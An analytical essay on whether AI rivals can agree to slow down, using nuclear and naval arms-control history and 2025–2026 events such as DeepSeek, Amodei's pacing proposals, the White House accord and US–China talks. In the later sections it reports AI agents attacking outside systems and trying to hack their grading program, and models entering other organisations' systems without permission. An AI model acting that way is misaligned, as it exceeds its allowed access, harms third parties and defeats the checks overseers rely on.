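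Some of this danger should lessen when rivals already know much of what the others know. An inspector learns nothing valuable from seeing a training method that his own country already uses. Coe and Vaynman similarly expect agreements to be easier between open societies, where outsiders already know a good deal. A lagging state might also have less weakness to hide if its models were close to its rival's. Between the world wars, British officials opposed inspections of their armed forces partly because these would have revealed how few supplies Britain had.

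However, companies still behave as if they have a great deal to lose. McCandlish said that publishing even rough figures for Anthropic's training runs would hurt it competitively, and AI companies usually keep such figures secret. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report suggest the same concern. A rival cannot learn an unreleased model's parameters, or how to break into a data centre, from published methods. Inspection puts those secrets at as much risk as before, and each additional party to an agreement is another government that might obtain them.

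Better instruments could ease the trade-off without any diffusion. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 became possible partly because American negotiators found a less intrusive way to inspect a missile factory. A sensor would show whether a missile leaving the factory was of a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. The chip features and network devices that Baker and colleagues describe are similarly meant to confirm what an AI cluster is doing without exposing its models or code. A neutral inspectorate could also help if every party trusted it to keep secrets, though the CIA reportedly infiltrated the United Nations inspection teams in Iraq.

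A leak from an AI inspection could also make later inspections harder. If inspectors leaked one developer's method for training with a sixth of the computing power, other developers could use it to run secret projects that are smaller and harder to find. Sharing methods openly would have a similar effect, because although the parties would have less to hide from one another's inspectors, the inspectors would need to look for projects a sixth of the size.

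## What nuclear and naval arms control suggest

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr proposed controlling the atomic bomb by sharing knowledge and accepting inspection. He put the idea to Churchill in May 1944 and to Roosevelt that August, a year before the public knew the bomb existed. His *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950) included parts of the memoranda he had written for the American government, which he published to revive discussion of an arms race that was by then under way.

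### Bohr's argument for openness

Bohr thought the American lead would not last. The bomb project had turned out smaller than its planners might have expected, and its scientists kept finding easier ways to make the explosive material, so any nation with large industries might soon be able to build bombs. He told Roosevelt that without an agreement, "any temporary advantage, however great, may be outweighed by a perpetual menace".

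He wanted the leader to make an early offer. The first conversation need not reveal any secrets, because the Americans could ask their allies what each would concede if known physics led to such a weapon. If they waited until weapons programmes were well advanced, the same offer would look like coercion, and no great nation would accept it.

Neither leader took up the idea. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), Roosevelt came away thinking that Bohr might be a security risk. In August 1945 the American government did publish a semi-technical account of how it had built the bomb. The Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies of a translation, which helped the Soviet programme. Bohr had wanted open factories as well as open science, but both countries kept their factories closed, so the report helped the bomb to spread without reassuring anybody.

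The bomb spread more slowly than Niels Bohr expected. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed it, recalled in The New York Review of Books in 1964 that Bohr had thought the immense enterprises of 1943 would not be so hard for a nation to repeat in 1953 or 1963.

Openness could have been dangerous too. Before the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, several American generals favoured using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to threaten war. Zaidi and Dafoe think complacency was one reason the United States never attacked. American planners assumed in one war plan that the American nuclear monopoly would probably last until 1956. Full openness would have shown the Americans how little time they had left, and credible news of Soviet progress might have prompted a war.

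### The Baruch Plan

The United States proposed international control in 1946, when it was the only country with the bomb. In March, a group of experts that included Oppenheimer suggested a United Nations authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. The authority would distribute the plants among several countries, so that no state would have a large head start if the agreement collapsed.

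Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the official plan in June, made the terms harsher. No country could veto punishment for a violation, and punishment might include atomic attack. The Soviet Union would first have to reveal its uranium and facilities, while the United States went on making bombs. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, objected that these two secrets were all the Soviet Union had to bargain with. Moscow replied by proposing that the United States destroy its bombs within three months. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan with ten votes, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

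The American nuclear monopoly is a bad precedent for the idea that a clear leader can negotiate restraint. The United States used its monopoly to propose terms that the Soviet Union would not accept, and it kept building bombs. Its stockpile grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949, the year of the first Soviet test. There was only one nuclear power and one serious challenger, so having few parties was not enough to produce an agreement.

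Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure overdetermined, so the gap alone doesn't explain it. They point out that Stalin was committed to building a bomb, inspectors would have exposed Soviet secrets, and the two countries were quarrelling over Europe. They think nuclear and conventional parity might have helped, but list it among distant possibilities, alongside a far less expansionist Soviet Union.

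### The test ban of 1963

Some agreements did not require parity. When the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in 1963, the United States still had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union.

The limits of detection shaped the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. Seismic instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspections, which the Soviets regarded as a cover for espionage. According to Coe and Vaynman, the two sides eventually accepted inspections in principle but disagreed about how many. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground.

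France and China refused to sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty and tested in the atmosphere for years afterward. The treaty was still worthwhile for its members, because the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain could greatly reduce the world's radioactive fallout without the other two. In Schelling's terms, the smallest useful coalition was smaller than the full group of nuclear powers. But the treaty did little to slow the arms race. Testing continued underground, and the United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after signing.

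### Did parity make SALT possible?

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) are the best historical evidence that rivals cooperate once they are evenly matched. In January 1964 the United States proposed freezing both sides' missiles, bombers and missile defences, which would have left the Soviet Union behind in numbers. The Soviets refused. The United States suggested talks again in December 1966, and the encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties* says that the Soviets gave no clear answer until May 1968, when they had numerical parity in sight.

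The SALT I talks began in November 1969 and produced two agreements in May 1972. One limited missile defences, and the other froze launchers for five years at the levels below. These figures come from *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, a history by the Federation of American Scientists.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missile launchers, including those under construction | 1,054 | 1,618 |
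| Submarine missile launchers, starting level | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine missile launchers, maximum if older launchers were scrapped | 710 | 950 |

These numbers are far from equal, but parity in 1972 meant that each side was ahead in something the other feared. The Americans accepted the numbers partly because they led in long-range bombers and were fitting several warheads to each missile. They also had plans for 12 missile-defence sites, while the Soviets had a limited system around Moscow.

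Coe and Vaynman offer a different explanation. In 1964 the Americans thought they could not check a freeze without inspections, which the Soviets rejected and American officials privately disliked too. Better satellites then let each side count the other's launchers. The agreement's terms support this account because they limited silos and submarines, which a satellite can see, instead of the missiles inside them. The U.S. State Department's documentary history also shows that in July 1969, before the talks began, Nixon's officials set up a panel to study monitoring.

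The timing is less convincing, because American satellites had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1960, although they improved after 1964. Parity and better satellites also arrived during the same few years, so one success and one failure cannot show which mattered more. Still, it seems that parity gave the Soviets a reason to accept a freeze and satellites allowed the Americans to stop demanding inspections. If so, parity without satellites would probably have produced another deadlock.

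Political relations also mattered. Garrity and Mahan's *Nixon and Arms Control* uses secret White House recordings to show that Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger treated SALT as one tactic within détente, their broader effort to stabilise relations with Moscow. Nixon thought that Soviet civilian leaders wanted better relations because of economic trouble and their quarrel with China. He also had funding problems, since Congress was reluctant to pay for the missile defences he was using as a bargaining chip.

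Détente helps to explain the timing of the SALT talks, which the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had delayed by more than a year. The case that détente was necessary is weaker, because an analysis in War on the Rocks finds that states have managed arms control in tense periods as well as calm ones. Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) instead points to uncertainty from domestic political change, such as a new leader. That fits SALT only partly, because the Soviets had agreed to talks before Nixon's election. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that governments often support an agreement for several reasons at once, and the treaty on missile defences combined disarmament, stability and the pursuit of advantage.

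The Soviet Union reached parity with the United States only after a large buildup. It had four intercontinental missiles in 1961 and more than 1,600 launchers built or under construction by 1972. It added about 500 missiles during the talks. Afterwards, both countries could still put more warheads on each missile. If AI systems become dangerous at some fixed level of capability, two rivals that wait for parity before making an agreement may both pass that level first.

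### An agreement against newcomers

While the superpowers were approaching parity, Britain, France and China tested their first nuclear weapons, in 1952, 1960 and 1964 respectively. These newcomers made restraint harder for the original two. When the United States announced a limited missile defence in 1967, it gave a possible Chinese attack as the main reason, although the system also affected the balance with Moscow. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* records that the United States withdrew from the treaty on missile defences in 2002. President George W. Bush said the country needed protection from smaller hostile states. Russia was also much weaker by then than the Soviet Union had been, so the gap between the two powers may have mattered as much to the decision as the newcomers did.

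The threat of more countries getting nuclear weapons also led the superpowers to cooperate. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognised five nuclear powers. Every other member promised not to acquire the bomb, in return for help with civilian nuclear energy and a promise from the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament.

*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) argues that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty worked because the United States and the Soviet Union colluded. Both had seen how an ally with its own bomb could disrupt an alliance. France left NATO's military command in 1966, and China became a rival of the Soviet Union, which had once helped its nuclear programme. So the superpowers behaved partly like a cartel, coercing states that stayed outside the treaty or broke it. This coercion was practical only because most states accepted the bargain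 voluntarily.

Suppose that 30 countries could build nuclear weapons and that the superpowers can coerce only five of them. A nonproliferation treaty then has to be attractive enough for the other 25 to comply by choice. If only 15 do, ten remain free to build weapons, and each country that builds them gives its neighbours a reason to do the same. Collusion between the superpowers makes coercion easier, because a country under pressure from one can't turn to the other for protection.

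More than 30 states have explored nuclear weapons, and nine have them now. Some countries would have stopped without the Non-Proliferation Treaty because of the cost or a lack of enemies, so these figures don't prove that the treaty made the difference. Coe and Vaynman also examined how the superpowers reacted to states that refused to join or comply, and concluded that the treaty had substantially reduced proliferation. Earlier studies had disagreed. In a roundtable published by H-Diplo/ISSF, Coe criticised an account of American policy for neglecting the Soviet role.

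If they are right, fear of diffusion led the United States and the Soviet Union to work together to end it, but the two enemies kept racing each other. At the treaty's signing, President Johnson announced the plan for strategic arms talks, but the Soviet Union added hundreds of missiles before those talks produced a limit. An agreement between the United States and China against the misuse of AI could likewise leave the two countries racing each other.

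### Five navies and a fixed ratio

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the major naval powers froze the gaps between their fleets instead of waiting for them to close. The treaty limited total battleship tonnage in the ratio 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan, with 1.75 each for France and Italy. Japan had wanted 70% of the American tonnage and accepted 60%. In return, the Americans and British promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific.

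The five powers needed no inspectors to verify their limits on battleships. Shipyards took years to build a battleship and usually worked in the open, so the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new one before long, according to Coe and Vaynman. The powers failed to agree similar limits on armies and air forces. A country could quickly turn conscripts into soldiers and airliner factories into bomber factories, so only intrusive inspections could have verified such limits, and governments feared what inspectors might learn. American officials worried that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

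The limits on battleships held for more than a decade, although all five navies responded by building large cruisers up to the size the treaty allowed. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, also limited cruisers, but France and Italy did not accept its main limits. Competition shifted similarly from atmospheric to underground tests after 1963, and from launchers to warheads after 1972. An AI agreement that limited only computing power would encourage developers to put more effort into better methods.

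The naval treaty system ended when Japan demanded equality and gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave. Many Japanese naval officers had always resented the ratio, and the politicians who defended the treaties had lost ground. A nationalist shot the prime minister months after his government signed the 1930 treaty. The army seized Manchuria in 1931, which made war with the other naval powers more likely. The United States had not built all the ships its quota permitted, so a naval race looked less hopeless to Japan than it had in 1922.

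The number of parties mattered somewhat, since one departure ended the limits for all five. But the same five powers had signed the treaty in 1922, and Japan's changed politics and its hope of doing better outside the treaty contributed more to the failure.

### Where each side expects a race to lead

This suggests that how each side expects the gap to change matters, as well as its current size. Suppose one country has 60% of its rival's strength, an agreement would keep it there, and avoiding a race would save each country the equivalent of 5 percentage points. The value of the agreement then depends on what share the weaker country would reach in an open race.

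| Expected share after an open race | Value of a freeze to the weaker country | Value of a freeze to the stronger country |
|---|---|---|
| Both expect 40% | +25 | −15 |
| Both expect 60% | +5 | +5 |
| Both expect 90% | −25 | +35 |
| Weaker expects 90%, stronger expects 40% | −25 | −15 |

If both countries expect the ratio to stay the same, they can freeze it and save money. Parity probably helps because neither side expects the ratio to shift much in its favor. When both expect the ratio to shift in the same country's favor, the other country can offer concessions and still benefit. In the third row, for example, the stronger country could give up something worth 30 points, and both would gain. In the last row no concession works, because each country expects the ratio to shift in its own favor.

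The last row resembles 1946, when Stalin thought he could catch up and many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years. In 1922 Japan could expect to fall further behind if the United States completed the ships it had planned, and the American government wanted to avoid paying for them. In 1972 each side could see the other gaining in one area, so they traded limits on missile defences for limits on launchers. This reading relies on hindsight and only a few cases, and historians know less about Soviet deliberations than about American ones.

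Diffusion affects these expectations in AI too. A follower that quickly copies its rival's advances expects to catch up and has little reason to accept permanent second place. A leader that expects AI to speed up its own research may believe it will pull away, which puts the two in the last row. If the leader instead accepts that others will soon copy its work, it has a reason to offer concessions while it still has something to give, which is essentially what Bohr advised Roosevelt to do.

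### What carries over to AI

A fixed ratio works better for chips than for models. Japan could not gain a battleship by studying an American one, so the ratio stayed as the treaty had set it. An AI developer that is behind can keep copying a leader that has slowed down, so the gap closes even if neither side cheats. Negotiators could set quotas for computing power, as the naval powers did for tonnage, but preserving a lead in capability would be much harder.

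The speed of copying is also the main difficulty with a non-proliferation treaty for AI. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States did, even with the published report and spies inside the American project, because making the bomb material took huge plants. Coe and Vaynman point out that such plants are few and hard to disguise, whereas a government could turn finished material into weapons at many military bases. Inspectors therefore have years to notice a nuclear programme. But anyone with suitable chips can use a powerful AI model as soon as they have its parameters. The United States and China could restrict the sale of chips and the release of dangerous models, but they could not recall a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

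Parity in AI may also be less calming than nuclear parity. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that extra nuclear weapons add little to a country's security once it can survive an attack and destroy its attacker, but they see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being useful. Two countries with a thousand missiles each could tolerate some cheating, since 50 hidden missiles would add only 5% to one side's force. But a country that secretly improved its AI might be able to use it to make the next improvement faster.

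AI is also far more valuable commercially than the early bomb was, and private companies do most of the development. Companies had some influence on earlier arms control too. American shipbuilders paid a lobbyist, William Shearer, to work against limits at the Geneva naval conference of 1927, though it failed mainly because Britain and the United States disagreed about cruisers. Baruch's plan returned most uranium mining and refining to private industry. But the governments that signed the naval and nuclear treaties owned the warships and the bombs. Nixon could promise that the United States would build no new missile silos because the government owned all of them. A president who promised to slow AI development would first need the legal power to slow the companies, and could face opposition from investors who had paid for their data centres.

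## What developers and governments did in 2025 and 2026

The release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 was a good test of whether a narrower capability gap makes rivals more willing to accept a truce. A Chinese company had come close to the best American models at a lower cost, and American stocks lost $1 trillion in value on the news.

### The reaction to DeepSeek

President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" and told American industry to concentrate on winning, according to Fortune's *Trump calls DeepSeek a ‘wake-up call’ for U.S. tech* (2025). The law firm Mintz's briefing *DeepSeek’s Rise Creates Urgency and Uncertainty* (2025) reports that lawmakers and technology companies asked him for tighter controls on chip exports and for tariffs on imported chips. Amodei thought many people were greatly overstating the threat to American leadership, but he argued in *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and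 Export Controls* that the new models made export controls more important than they had been a week earlier.

Some critics of the export controls also wanted the United States to stay ahead. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress, because engineers in China were finding ways to do more with fewer chips. It also said that broad controls would cost American companies sales while doing little for American leadership. Goldstein and Salib's proposal for a truce went against the prevailing view at the time.

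This reaction counts against the prediction that a narrower gap will by itself lead to restraint. It counts less against Goldstein and Salib's advice, because they accept that competitors who are level should go as fast as they can if nobody has called off the race. DeepSeek did not set the direction of American policy. Trump had announced a privately funded $500 billion programme of AI infrastructure just days before he commented on R1 (Meyer, 2025).

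One of Trump's remarks fits the optimistic view of diffusion better. He said a faster and cheaper way of building models could be good for the United States, which makes sense if American companies can copy Chinese advances too.

### Fear of misuse in 2026

By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model had drawn attention to what criminals might do with advanced AI. Trump planned to sign an executive order on the subject on 21 May, with technology executives present, but he disliked the text and cancelled the event. According to Newsday, he told reporters that the United States was leading China and everybody else, and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead.

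In early June, the US president signed an order that lets frontier developers voluntarily share their most advanced cyber models with the government. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes this order and a national security memorandum of 6 June as signs of a more cautious approach, although the stated aim of both was to speed up AI adoption.

In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies met officials at the White House, and the meeting produced a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller laboratories were unhappy with the secrecy. This is a mild example of how new entrants can make cooperation harder. A few large companies can agree on terms in one meeting, but newcomers who had no part in it have less reason to respect those terms.

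### Amodei's case for slowing down

The public statement *Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026, and Amodei adopted the phrase in his September essay. One of the two reasons he gave for slowing down was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors.

His second reason was the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident (Hugging Face hosts AI models for other developers). A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

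Neither of the reasons Amodei gave concerns rivals catching up, although some commentators had concluded from Moonshot's K3 in July that China had done so. The omission is only modest evidence that parity played no part, since the head of a company preparing to sell shares would be unlikely to say that its competitors had caught up. But Amodei also said he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones, so researchers would have had no good use for the extra time. By his account, he changed his mind because of what the models could do, not because of which companies or countries had them.

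He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed to this step alone.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. They would need government support, because some forms of coordination raise legal problems.
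3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by then. Amodei still rejected a complete pause, partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. He also wanted the United States to keep its export controls while it negotiated with China.

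Amodei therefore treated China much the same in 2026 as he had after DeepSeek, but he had changed his view of how fast American companies should go. The table compares the two periods more generally.

| | January 2025 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese model that seemed to close the gap | R1 | K3 |
| Progress at American developers | No comparable jump | Much faster since about the summer |
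| AI agents attacking outside systems | No comparable incident | The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident |
| American response | Calls to compete harder | Calls to slow down, alongside calls to stay ahead |

The gap seemed to narrow both times, so it alone cannot explain why the response changed. Faster progress and the incident are more likely causes, but they came in the same summer, so we can't tell from this one case how much each mattered. The narrower gap may still have mattered in combination with them. If Chinese developers had been years behind, the same incident might have given Washington less reason to talk to Beijing.

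### Would slowing down help China?

The main objection to Amodei's plan is that China would catch up. He thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the danger, and that coordinated pacing could provide that time without giving up the American lead.

Suppose the United States is eight months ahead, as CAISI estimated when it tested DeepSeek's V4, and American developers take an extra year to reach some critical level of capability. If Chinese developers keep up their speed through their own research, they will get there four months before the Americans, or 16 months before if the Americans take two extra years. But if Chinese developers can only copy American models, they can't reach that level until the Americans have, and they will still arrive eight months later.

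So the objection depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying, which is also the point in dispute over distillation. An American official who thinks distillation is the main reason the gap has narrowed should expect China to slow down when the United States does. Someone who gives most of the credit to Chinese engineers has more reason to fear that the United States would slow down alone.

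Amodei proposes keeping the chip controls, which would slow China's own research as well. This could preserve the American lead while American companies slowed down, but it makes his third step harder, because Chinese commentators already suspected that the safety proposals were meant to hold their country back.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is his preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed that companies with frontier models should have four layers of control:

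- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should also make sure that their models do not hack other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
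- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Safety incidents seem to have been the main reason for the accord. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) describes the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far.

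The accord has no penalties, creates no new legal duties and sets no limit on speed. Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards, and the text leaves open turning the measures into law later. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility.

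The accord includes something like the first step of Amodei's plan, though an outside auditor need not have the same access as an employee. It leaves out the limits on speed in his second step. The six companies thus accepted the parts that would burden them least, and Gan does not expect the accord to slow the race. Their willingness to sign is therefore weak evidence of whether they could keep a promise to go more slowly.

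Self-policing also relies on executives heeding safety warnings. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. Under the accord, an outside evaluator and a board committee should now also hear of such warnings. But if the directors ignored them too, nobody could fine the company or make it stop.

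### The agreements between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in September, as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington. On the last day of the visit, 25 September, the White House summarised the results in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

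The American and Chinese governments promised to continue their dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Their announcements are nearly identical, except that the Americans wrote "super intelligence" and the Chinese wrote "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would have to tell the other.

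Treasury Secretary Bessent said in November that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. At the September summit, however, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

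A hotline can be useful without slowing anyone down. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese bank by accident, the US government would want to explain quickly that it had not ordered an attack. But neither government has a reason to use the hotline to announce a breakthrough. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing depends on how long one side's progress stays hidden from the other, and a hotline does little to shorten that time.

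Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with competition. Three days before the meeting, the US government had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

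The Shenzhen agreement is hard to credit to a narrower gap, because Presidents Biden and Xi had reached a similar understanding about the use of nuclear weapons in November 2024, two months before DeepSeek released R1. Agreements like these are easier to accept than a slowdown because neither country has to give up any progress, so even a country that expects to win can sign them.

### How the record compares with the three views

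None of these agreements limits how fast anyone may improve AI. If diffusion weakens the reason to race, governments should become more willing to accept such a limit as their rivals catch up. The United States and China began to talk as Chinese models improved, and Berkowitz reads the September agreement as an admission that they are serious competitors. But officials cited shared risks and possible misunderstandings as their reasons, and nobody in either government appears to have said that a close race made winning less worthwhile.

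By Basu's account, Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly seeking funding at about $1.4 trillion. Investors would not value two rivals so highly if they expected one to take nearly everything. The stakes therefore seem less winner-take-all than talk of a race implies, though the rewards still seem large enough to race for.

There is little evidence here on whether having more parties makes agreement harder, because only six companies signed the accord and only two governments set up the incident channel. In these two cases, having fewer parties did not lead to a more demanding agreement. The six companies accepted more detailed controls than the two governments did, and the governments did not agree on a slowdown even though only two parties had to consent. The concern about having more parties applies most strongly to agreements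 that a single party can ruin by cheating, and nobody has signed one yet.

Trump twice gave the American lead as his reason for avoiding new safety measures, although some hold that a clear leader has room for restraint. Like House Speaker Johnson, he wanted to protect the lead and showed no interest in using it to improve safety.

The evidence from companies is more favourable. Anthropic was ahead when Amodei called for pacing, and by his own account it has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. He also argues that a leading company has more power to raise its competitors' safety standards, though he concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. OpenAI had no clear lead, but after its accidents its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would put off going public until it could make confident decisions about safety.
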